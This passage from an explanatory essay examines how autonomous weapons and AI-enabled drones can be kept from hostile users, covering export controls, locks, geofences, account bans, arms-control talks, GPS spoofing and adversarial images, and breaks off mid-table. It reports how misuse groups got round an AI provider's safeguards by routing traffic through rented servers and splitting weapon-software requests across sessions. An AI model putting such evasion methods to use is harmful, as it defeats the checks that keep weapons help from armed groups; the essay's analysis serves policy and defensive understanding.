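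A code lock also depends on getting the code to the weapon. The US Navy did without permissive action links at sea, partly because communicating with submarines is difficult, and jamming can make it difficult to communicate with drones too. At the port, the best place for a code lock is probably the missile's fuze. The port can store its missiles under guard and count them, and a group that captured a drone carrying a missile could not arm the missile, though it could still remove the explosive.

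### Export controls

Export controls can block a sale to hostile users before any lock on the system is needed. Chertoff proposed adding military autonomous weapons and their critical parts to the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose member states agree on which goods are sensitive and write them into their own export laws. Companies need a licence to sell listed items abroad, and governments tell one another which sales they allow and refuse. States at the UN agreed in 2019 that anyone developing such weapons should consider the risk of terrorists acquiring them, and licensing is one of the few ways to address that risk.

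Export licensing works best against the open sale of a complete weapon to a buyer the exporter's government distrusts. It does not stop a government that wants to arm a group, as Iran armed Hezbollah. It also works poorly for ordinary parts. An item suits the Wassenaar list if few countries outside the arrangement supply it, governments can specify it clearly and control its export, and no other regime already covers it. A missile-carrying drone meets these conditions fairly well, but a small general-purpose computer does not.

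Carelessly worded export controls can do harm by covering legitimate software. In 2013 the Wassenaar members tried to control surveillance software, but their wording covered almost any program that used a software flaw, including tools that security researchers needed to find and repair such flaws. The members took until December 2017 to agree on changes. A drone control could repeat the mistake if it covered "software that recognises vehicles in camera images", because that would include driver aids in ordinary cars. Chertoff accepted that export controls leak, and compared them to overlapping sieves that each make acquisition more expensive.

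A strike in Ukraine shows how large the gaps in access controls are. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts believe the drones were fully autonomous. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside them, which cost a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that hit the station was unencrypted, so the experts could examine its stored terrain images and code that they said showed which kinds of target it had learned to attack.

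According to this account, a person programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and once there, it chose its final target, such as a propane tank. It may not have chosen to hit people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians.

The evidence comes mainly from officials and experts on one side of the war. The reporters photographed Nvidia modules in two other wrecked drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the drone in the fatal attack. The missing antenna is limited evidence, because a drone steered through an optical cable doesn't need one either. The code is stronger evidence, but it is the hardest for outsiders to check.

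The origin of the computer is less open to dispute. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that Nvidia does not sell this model in Russia but resellers supply it. Russia is a state with money and a procurement service, so the strike is not direct evidence of what an armed group could buy. But a group would need far fewer computers, and a few small, consumer-priced devices are easier to hide in ordinary trade than a military order.

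*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes a case of such trade. A man who called himself a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau wanted German magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields. He used Claude to find intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong and to write enquiries that hid who the final user was. The stated purpose was civilian biomedical work. A licensing officer who saw only one step of the process would have had little reason to refuse it.

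### User locks, fences and remote shutdown

An authorised-user lock can stop someone who has obtained the machine from operating it. The lock may require a code, a fingerprint or a token that the operator carries. It works well against a thief in a hurry, as with the stolen police handgun that Galliott and Scholz describe, because the thief may want to fire within minutes. But someone who steals a drone can take it home and replace the part that checks the fingerprint. A lock also does not help if someone forces the operator at gunpoint to unlock the drone, or steals both her token and her code.

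A geographic restriction, or geofence, limits where a machine will work. For example, a geofenced drone compares its position with a stored map and will not take off near an airport. This prevents much careless flying. It does not stop a group that builds its own drone from parts and installs flight software without a geofence, and a forged position signal can make a geofenced drone miscalculate its location and fly where it should be blocked.

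Remote disabling is meant to make a system unusable after it has been stolen. In the simplest form, headquarters sends a shutdown message when a drone goes missing. The drone works until it receives the message, so a thief can block the message by removing the antenna or keeping the drone in a metal-lined room. By the time he takes it out, he may have changed the software.

With an expiring permission, the drone is disabled by default and works only if it has received a signed renewal within, say, the past hour. A thief who cuts it off from headquarters therefore also disables it. This is closer to a permissive action link, and it is clearly the better design against theft. But the armed group can ground the port's whole fleet by jamming the renewals for an hour. If the port lengthens the period to a day, grounding the fleet becomes harder, though a thief gets up to 24 hours with a working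 drone. No setting removes both problems, because the drone cannot detect whether a thief's metal box or an enemy's jammer is blocking the renewals.

Attackers may also target the disabling channel itself. A group that stole the shutdown key could switch the drones off a few minutes before its boat arrived, without having to defeat their weapons rules, kernel or monitors. Civil systems already attract similar attempts. Anthropic describes criminals who broke into an energy company and claimed they could control the charging current of car chargers in customers' homes. They may have been exaggerating, but the charger company's remote connection would make such control possible.

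Designers can limit the damage from a remote shutdown command by requiring two people to sign it, letting each message disable only one drone, and having the drone fly to a safe landing place instead of stopping its motors over a crowd. Each of these measures also slows the response to a real theft.

### Identity checks and account bans

An AI company that runs a model on its own computers has an advantage over a drone maker because its customers never possess the product. It can check who they are and where they connect from, refuse their requests and close their accounts. Anthropic's report on misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 shows both the value and the limits of this control.

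The case closest to an intelligent adaptive system began in mid-May 2026. A small team, which Anthropic judged to be Russian freelancers and not a state body, used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. The software was meant to share information across the swarm and steer each drone to its target by camera. A small language model on board would decide whether to attack, observe or return. As designed, the system could select a target, including a person, and trigger the explosion without human approval. The team trained its image classifier on combat footage from Ukraine, with targets divided into "enemy" and "friendly", and instructed the system to spare Russian equipment. The team also tested the software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards.

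The team got round Anthropic's geographic controls by sending its traffic through rented servers. Eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the team did only ordinary freelance programming. A stricter identity check might have passed most of them, because their owners really were programmers with civilian customers. Checks on stated identity have a similar weakness, as a user whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese defence industry had posed as a supplier to the American one.

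Anthropic also banned a cell in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The cell hid what the software was for and divided the work among many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. Claude's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the cell's requests. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

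That question bears on Chertoff's argument that hostile groups lack tacit knowledge. Such groups used to lack an experienced engineer who could look at a failed test and suggest a cause, and a language model now does part of that job. The rocket still failed, so the help did not replace practice with the hardware, but the cell was getting that practice and using the model's advice as it did so.

Banning a user stops further help but does not take back what they have already obtained. The Yemeni cell had built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform runs on local computers with a local model, and Anthropic acknowledges that closing the consultant's account did not affect it.

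The number of hostile users that such bans miss is unknown. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, points out that Anthropic gives no overall figures for the scale of misuse. The published cases are necessarily ones the company noticed.

Another way to judge a ban is by how good the next-best model is. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports a test in which each model wrote software to steer a simulated quadcopter into a vehicle 300 to 450 metres away, using a camera but no satellite navigation. Each trial had twelve launches, and after each one the model saw the flight data and could revise its code. The table compares Claude Opus 5, which users reach through an account, with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

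| Simulated target | Opus 5 hits | Kimi K3 hits |
|---|---|---|
| Parked, brightly coloured vehicle | 80% | 15% |
| Same vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 1.6% |
| All nine settings together | 20% | 1.6% |

No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys. Going by these figures, a group that lost its Claude account in September 2026 and switched to Kimi K3 would have had a considerably less capable model. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though it also warns that the downloadable models are capable enough to cause concern. Closing accounts helps only until a better model is free to download, because nobody can cut off a user's access to a model that runs on their own machine.

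Hostile users can also use someone else's account. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole an API key, the password that a company's software uses to reach the model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Because their requests carried a paying customer's credentials, they would have looked legitimate to an automatic credential check.

Anthropic notes that anyone can download agent frameworks that automate each step of a cyberattack, and a banned user may be able to connect one to another model. Fixing the weaknesses that attackers exploit helps no matter which model they use. One criminal in the report scanned 1.8 million Android apps for access keys that developers had left in the code, and closing the criminal's AI account would not secure those keys.

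### Who may set or lift the limits

With every access control, someone still decides who gets access. For the permissive action link, that was the US president, who imposed the lock on his own forces. For commercial systems, it is often the manufacturer, which can later reverse its decision.

In January 2025, DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, replaced its enforced no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. For about a decade, DJI had blocked its drones from entering certain zones, such as those around major airports, unless the pilot obtained an unlock. The company argued that operators are responsible for their flights, and that the authorities now had a better means of enforcement in Remote ID, which broadcasts a drone's identity and position. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airspace, had never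 required the blocks.

DJI's argument about responsibility is reasonable, and the change means that legitimate pilots, including emergency services, no longer have to unlock a zone before an urgent flight. But the geofence was most useful against people who did not know the rules or were not paying attention, and they are also the most likely to dismiss a warning. The change probably mattered less for determined attackers, who could already fly something else. A manufacturer can also remove a geofence in a software update, so anyone relying on one can lose that protection without any attack.

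In Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department, the user asking the company to lift its limits was a state, and the company refused. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

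The department argues that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations an army may carry out, and that the supplier's restrictions might make a system fail during an operation. Anthropic replies that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Anthropic also argued in court that the department was punishing it for its views on AI safety.

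Both sides have a point about who should control access. An army that depends on a model its maker can restrict faces something like a disabling channel under foreign control, even if the maker means well. A contract term is less dangerous in this respect than a technical block, because breaching it does not switch the model off. However, a contract that permits "any lawful use" leaves the user to judge what is lawful, and no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons. Limits that go beyond existing law therefore need another source, such as new legislation or a supplier's terms. Voters can remove a government that sets such limits badly but have no similar power over a company. This is a reason to prefer legislation, though a weaker one while the legislation does not exist.

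The courts have so far disagreed. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down a designation the department had made under a separate law. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation unlawful retaliation. She did not order the department to keep buying Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a customer may reject a supplier's terms, but the government may not use other powers to punish the supplier for insisting on them.

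On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority gave weight to the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. Anthropic said it was considering asking the full court to review the decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court rehears the case, the department can keep Claude out of its systems under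 the 2018 law, while Lin's order blocks the wider measures against the company.

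## The human-responsibility view: the law binds people, so people must decide

When a contract permits "any lawful use" of an AI model, someone must decide what is lawful. Supporters of the human-responsibility view argue that this must be a person. The law of armed conflict places duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, and a drone cannot owe a duty, stand trial or pay compensation. Software can help people meet their duties, for instance by blocking a shot near a ferry, but supporters of this view hold that people cannot transfer those duties to a machine.

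The leading advocate is the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law and helps victims of war. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, concerns weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention after someone activates them. Such a weapon fires when its sensors detect something that matches a general profile, such as the shape and speed of a type of vehicle. The person who activates it therefore doesn't know exactly what it will hit, when, or where.

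The law requires the people who plan or order an attack to judge whether it is lawful. The ICRC concludes that they must judge in advance every strike the weapon could make throughout the area and period in which it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. They can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

The effect of a time limit is easy to calculate in an invented case. The port drones wait for the operator to confirm each target, so they are not autonomous weapons in the ICRC's sense. Suppose headquarters drops that step and lets them fire at any boat that approaches the fuel berth at more than 30 knots. If a civilian speedboat happens to match this profile once every 50 hours on average, at random, the chance that the drones will meet at least one is:

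chance = 1 − e^(−hours / 50)

This gives 2% for one hour, 21% for twelve hours and 97% for a week. A commander who expects an attack might be able to justify the hour, but not the week. The estimate also depends on a rate that will change on the first warm weekend of summer, a change the commander ought to foresee.

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those that target people. It would allow others only within limits on their targets, duration, area and scale, away from civilians, and under a supervisor who can step in and switch them off. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) also proposed restricting the permitted weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as warships and military radars. That would rule out the port's automatic mode, because a speedboat becomes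 a military target only through how it is used. The restriction would protect boaters well but deny the port an automatic defence against the attack it most fears.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three rules of humanitarian law govern the conduct of an attack:

- **Distinction:** attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may aim only at the former. If they doubt whether someone is a civilian, they must presume that he is.
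- **Proportionality:** attackers must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause excessive harm to civilians, the question in the boathouse example. Only a concrete and direct military advantage counts in the balance.
- **Precautions:** attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians. They must give a warning if circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

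The law judges a commander by what a reasonable person would have concluded from the information available at the time. A strike may therefore have been lawful even if it killed a hidden family, or unlawful even if it killed nobody. This is one reason the ICRC insists on human judgement. Another is that proportionality is difficult to code. The duty to call off an attack also affects weapon design, because if a weapon takes an hour to find its target, someone or something has to be able to stop it during that hour.

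### Why the law binds armed groups too

Humanitarian law applies to an armed group once the group is organised and its fighting is intense enough to count as an armed conflict. Article 3, common to all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, then binds "each Party to the conflict", and customary law adds the three rules above. The group never signed any of these rules, but lawyers usually explain that it is bound because a state's consent binds everyone on its territory, or because individuals can commit war crimes whoever they fight for. A criminal gang or a lone attacker outside an armed conflict falls under ordinary criminal law.

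Few institutions can hold an armed group to these rules. Such a group cannot join the treaties, so treaty members cannot question it at their meetings, and the courts most likely to try its members usually belong to its enemy. The International Criminal Court can try them, but only if it has jurisdiction and someone hands them over. In 2016 it convicted Ahmad al-Faqi al-Mahdi, a member of an armed group in Mali, for directing attacks on the shrines of Timbuktu in 2012.

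The law also offers rebels little in return for obeying it. In a war between states, neither side may prosecute the other's soldiers merely for fighting, but a state may jail a rebel for taking up arms even if he chose his targets carefully. Some groups still want to look lawful, and Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation, has persuaded dozens of them to renounce anti-personnel mines in writing. Such a group might also accept limits on its drones, but one that aims to spread fear has no reason to.

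### Rules that join security to law

None of the three rules requires an army to protect its drones from thieves and hackers, so any duty to do so has to come from another source. If the armed group fires a port drone through the operator's stolen account, the group commits the crime, and a state is not usually responsible for the acts of people it does not control.

One source is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its member states endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one of them, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security, protection against hacking and data spoofing, and the risks of proliferation and of acquisition by terrorist groups. "Data spoofing" includes the forged position signal at the port, so this principle touches on every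 route to subversion. But the principles are not binding, and "consider" sets no standard, so a state could comply by considering the risk and then accepting it.

The US defence department's Directive 3000.09 is more demanding, though it binds only the department. The current version, from January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It treats loss of control to unauthorised parties as a failure, which designers must guard against by protecting the weapon from tampering and cyberattack. Testers must also try the weapon against an enemy who adapts. Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a person must make any assessment it reserves to the operator.

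The directive may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The deadline had probably passed by late September, but the department had not released a new version, so the 2023 text remains the public standard.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is the most specific rule for civil systems, and it covers those the Act classes as high-risk. Makers of these systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the systems' lives. The systems must resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, makers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampering with ready-made model components, and inputs designed to make the model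 err. If a system keeps learning after sale, its makers must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs will feed into its later learning.

Under Article 15, unlike the 2019 principle, a maker who fails to comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). The rule therefore puts pressure on the company, which has money and customers to lose, rather than on the attacker.

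Its reach is narrower than it first looks:

- **Military systems:** the Act excludes systems made or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The port's armed drones fall outside it. If the port's customs officers used the same model for civil patrols, the exclusion would no longer cover that use.
- **Cars and drones:** driver aids and many civil drones come under separate vehicle and aviation laws. Article 15 does not apply to them directly, although the EU must take its requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.
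- **Tutoring programs:** a program that evaluates students and uses the results to steer their learning is high-risk, so Article 15 does cover it.

The Act was originally due to apply these duties from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk uses, including education, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On that timetable, nobody yet has to comply with Article 15, so it has no enforcement record.

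### The UN experts' draft of December 2025

No comparable treaty exists for weapons. Since 2017 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has discussed what one might contain, and from 2024 it worked on a single draft. The group's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) is the version closest to the ICRC's case. It affirms that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

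The draft would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. For other autonomous weapons it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and lists measures by which states should ensure it:

- **Command:** a responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- **Scale:** users restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that the weapon can make by itself.
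- **Mission parameters:** the weapon cannot significantly change them without human intervention, including through learning in real time.
- **Deactivation:** people can switch the weapon off in time, or it can disable or destroy itself.
- **Perimeter:** the weapon operates within a defined area and only against military objects.

States should also test weapons in realistic simulations, train operators, and guard against automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion without checking it.

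Several of these measures would help against hostile users, although the experts wrote them to protect civilians from the weapon's rightful owner. A drone that can make only two attacks in a small area is less useful to a thief, and one that disables itself is less useful still. But the 2025 draft contains no clause on hacking, spoofing or acquisition by terrorists, and on security against hostile users it requires less than a single sentence from 2019. It limits transfers only of weapons that cannot be used lawfully, so a port drone that can be used lawfully could go to a buyer who leaves it unguarded.

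### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026, after a last day of heavy editing behind closed doors. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a summary by the news agency IANS of reports by the *Washington Post* and the campaign group Human Rights Watch, describes what American and Russian diplomats had removed. The table compares these accounts with the December draft.

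| Subject | December 2025 draft | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control and judgement | Required | Still required |
| Ethical considerations | States ensure "due regard" for them | Deleted |
| Design and development | Limits apply to them as well as to use | References deleted |
| Governing law | International law, especially humanitarian law | Humanitarian law |
| "Predictable" and "reliable" operation | Words not used | Deleted from a later draft |
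| Explaining and tracing the system's decisions | Words not used | Deleted from a later draft |
| Human review of targets identified by AI | Only a general legal assessment by a human | Deleted from a later draft |

The safeguards in the last three rows were not in the December text. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists three further drafts, from June, July and 3 September 2026, so the experts probably added these safeguards over the summer and deleted them at the final session in September. Some of their substance may survive in different wording. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the adopted measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects. He also described the governing law as the international law "applicable in armed conflict", which is somewhat wider than humanitarian law alone.

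Losing the clause on human review probably matters most. IANS also cites an earlier *Washington Post* report on the American war with Iran, which said that a chatbot made by Anthropic helped the armed forces find almost 1,000 targets on the first day. That is about one target every 86 seconds, or some 14 minutes per target if ten teams had split the work equally around the clock. People may have reviewed every target carefully, but at that pace "human judgement" could also mean very little. A rule requiring review would have given investigators something to check.

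The attribution to the United States and Russia rests on documents and three unnamed people familiar with the talks, and neither government answered the newspaper's questions. Austria publicly confirmed part of the story. Its delegate complained at a preparatory meeting the following week that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Tan points out that several of the deleted terms resemble provisions in the United States' own policy, the department's Directive 3000.09.

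The rule on mission parameters seems to have survived. According to a United Nations transcript of that day's session, Türkiye said a few hours before the adoption that it understood paragraph 36D to still allow a weapon to act autonomously within parameters that a human had authorised. Türkiye also insisted that the text created no new legal obligations and that the word "must" only restated duties each state already had.

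At the same session, in den Bosch explained that the report defines an autonomous weapon by what a system is capable of doing, regardless of the purpose it was designed for. This is a sound choice for security. If a port drone could fire by itself but has a software setting that makes it wait for the operator, it would seem to count as an autonomous weapon, and an intruder would change that setting.

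In den Bosch's summary of the report covers the definition, humanitarian law, human control, a "broad range of risk mitigation measures", and accountability. Neither the summary nor the press accounts of the deletions mention hacking or terrorist acquisition. The summary is short and could have omitted a clause, but if the experts did restore the 2019 principle, their chair did not present it among the results.

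### The decision of 21 November 2026

The experts could only make recommendations to the CCW's Review Conference, which had the power to decide and met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the 128 member states gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons. They put off deciding whether the instrument will be legally binding.

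Most states that took a position wanted more. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. During the conference it counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single member can block an agreement.

The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia maintained that existing law already governs these weapons, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, as The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports. Austria had argued in September that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would solve nothing. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, but the proposal failed.

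ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Stop Killer Robots criticizing a "watered-down mandate" and Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, describing the outcome as "pushing the can down the road". The ICRC regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. His view has some merit, because the new mandate to "elaborate an instrument" goes beyond the group's earlier task of formulating elements for one. But the same states that weakened the September text will be able to veto the next one.

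Some observers and former officers therefore want a process outside the CCW. Campaigners did this for anti-personnel mines and won a full ban in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it, and in 2025 five states that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving it. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way would probably be stricter than anything the CCW can produce, but the states that build most of these weapons would probably not join.

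### Is existing law enough?

Russia argued at the September meeting that existing humanitarian law applies fully to weapons that use AI, so it sees no convincing reason to adopt extra prohibitions in advance. It considers human control important but would let each state decide what form that control takes. It also expects autonomous weapons to bring large advantages in complying with the law, much as Arkin does.

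The ICRC agrees that the present rules cover autonomous weapons, whatever the technology, and already prohibit some of them. The disagreement is about who fills in the details. Under existing law, a commander who leaves the port drones in automatic mode for a week must be able to foresee and limit their effects. One state might accept good test results as proof of that, while another might insist on a one-hour limit and a harbour closed to civilian traffic. If each state chooses its own form of control, both can claim to comply, and outsiders have no agreed standard for showing that either is wrong.

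A treaty with fixed limits would supply that measure, and engineers could build to it, because a runtime monitor can enforce limits such as an hour and a perimeter. A treaty that only repeated "appropriate human judgement" would add little, and after September such a treaty is a real possibility. So the case for new law depends largely on how specific the law would be.

### People who ignore the law

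A more basic objection is that no rule about human judgement will deter people who mean to commit a crime. Even a binding treaty would not stop the armed group from sending a captured drone into a crowd, and it might leave law-abiding forces with slower weapons than their enemies. The ICRC's position paper does not address this objection because it expressly excludes proliferation and misuse.

Law can still influence those around the hostile user, because they can be found and have something to lose. The UN Security Council's Resolution 1373, adopted in 2001, already obliges every state to stop the supply of weapons to terrorists. The December draft would require states to suppress violations by anyone under their jurisdiction, including armed groups on their territory. Article 15 requires manufacturers to build systems that withstand attackers.

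Open trade in factory-made anti-personnel mines has almost disappeared since the 1990s, even though several large producers stayed outside the mine ban treaty. Armed groups responded by making their own mines from fertiliser, batteries and scrap. They could respond to a treaty on autonomous weapons in the same way, by building drones from consumer parts. Such a treaty would therefore be more likely to keep purpose-built military systems from hostile groups than to keep them from having autonomous weapons at all.

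## Do the limits hold when an attacker deceives, commands or owns the machine?

How well a limit holds depends on how much of the machine an attacker can reach. An outsider may be able to change only what a drone's sensors receive. Someone with a stolen account can also give the drone orders, and a group that physically has the drone can eventually change any part of it. The armed group at the port could try all of these.

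### False satellite signals

On 19 June 2012, researchers from the University of Texas took control of a drone by sending it false satellite navigation signals, a technique called spoofing. The US Department of Homeland Security had invited them to try it at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. According to WIRED's *Drone Hijacking?* (2012), the drone was a small civilian model hovering at about 60 feet, and the researchers were on a hilltop a kilometre away. The signals made the drone's navigation system register a climb that was not happening, and a drone trying to hold its height responds by descending. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) describes the test as the first clear proof that someone could commandeer a drone this way.

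The test drone was easier to fool than the same model in normal use. *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (Unmanned Systems Technology, 2012) reports that the maker fitted all its products with a mode for flying without GPS, but that this mode was off during the test. The result therefore applies to drones that rely on satellite navigation alone. A month later, the team's leader, Humphreys, told Congress that the problem had no quick, easy and cheap fix and that no defence was foolproof, though affordable ones would make spoofing much harder (*Taking It to the House*, 2012). He recommended spoof-resistant navigation for non-recreational civil drones above 18 pounds (about 8 kg), and a digital signature on a civil GPS signal.

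Spoofing has since become routine near war zones. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, recorded 193% more reports of GPS spoofing in 2025 than in 2023. Reports of jamming, which blocks satellite signals instead of faking them, rose by 67%. Part of the increase could come from changes in reporting, because pilots don't report most incidents. ICAO (2026), the UN's aviation agency, estimates that they reported 2.6% to 8.1% of incidents a month between December 2025 and May 2026. Data that aircraft broadcast automatically are more complete. On 25 November 2026, EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, listed 43 regions of airspace, from Helsinki to Bangkok, that jamming or spoofing had affected in the previous week.

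Armed drones have also ended up in the wrong country. Ukrainian drones sent to attack Russian ports strayed into the Baltic states, some of them loaded with explosives, according to Reuters' *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026). Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) reports that one struck an empty oil tank in Latvia, and Euromaidan Press' *NATO shot down drone over Latvia. Russia’s electronic warfare sent it there* reports that another hit the chimney of an Estonian power station. On 19 May a Romanian fighter shot one down over Estonia. The Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) blames Russia for heavy spoofing and jamming at the time.

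Ukraine accuses Russia of deliberately diverting the drones. A senior Swedish military source told Reuters that Ukraine was flying them close to the border because Russia would not want to fire into NATO territory. Ukraine denies this. Both accounts could be true, since a drone flying beside a border needs only a small error to cross it. These cases are good evidence that armed drones go where their owners do not want them, but weaker evidence that spoofing is the cause.

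### Detecting a false position

Europe's Galileo satellites now broadcast the kind of signature that Humphreys wanted for GPS. Since 24 July 2025, compatible receivers have been able to check that a navigation message came from Galileo and that nobody has changed it. ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) reports that receivers distinguished genuine messages from altered ones in outdoor trials in Norway. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports that Romania already requires authenticated positions on its new patrol vessels, which do much the same work as the port drones.

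Galileo does not yet authenticate the timing of its signals, which receivers use to help work out their distance from each satellite. The European GNSS Service Centre acknowledges that the authentication service neither prevents spoofing nor protects against jamming. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) limits the service to uses that do not affect human safety, unless certified systems back it up. A rule about where an armed drone may fire affects human safety, so the port could not rely on the signature alone.

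The port drone's boundary monitor shows what happens without a second source. It orders the drone to brake when the edge of the town is 50 m away, the stopping distance at 20 m/s. Suppose that forged signals make the drone appear 300 m further from the town than it is:

real distance when braking starts = 50 − 300 = −250 m

Because the monitor applies a correct rule to a false position, it acts when the drone is already 250 m past the line, and the drone stops 300 m past it.

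A second estimate of position can expose the error. EASA tells aircrew to check their position by means other than satellites and to watch for signs such as a jump in the clock or an odd gap between airspeed and ground speed. A drone can make a similar check by estimating its position from its speed and heading. If this estimate drifts by up to 2% of the distance flown, it will be wrong by at most 24 m after a minute at 20 m/s, so a 300 m discrepancy with the satellite position stands out. After half an hour the drone has flown 36 km and the drift could reach 720 m, so the same discrepancy would no longer stand out. The drone therefore needs to correct its estimate regularly against a source other than satellites. A port can provide one more easily than an army on the move, because its radar and harbour wall stay in the same place.

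When the two estimates disagree, the drone cannot always determine which is wrong, so the cautious response is to withhold fire and return by landmarks. This keeps the limit intact, but it also lets the armed group disarm the port's drones for as long as it can make the estimates disagree. Detection therefore replaces a dangerous failure with a loss of protection, which is a large improvement for bystanders but may not be for the fuel berth.

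### Images that mislead a classifier

An attacker can also change what a camera sees so that the software mislabels it. Researchers have known since 2014 that small changes to an image, often too slight for a person to notice, can make a neural network give the wrong answer. The best-studied defence is adversarial training, in which engineers add such altered images, correctly labelled, to the network's training data.

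Aleksander Madry and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018). Their networks sorted small pictures into ten classes, such as ships, trucks and birds, and the attacker could change each colour value by up to about 3% of its range.

| Training | Correct on normal images | Correct on altered images |
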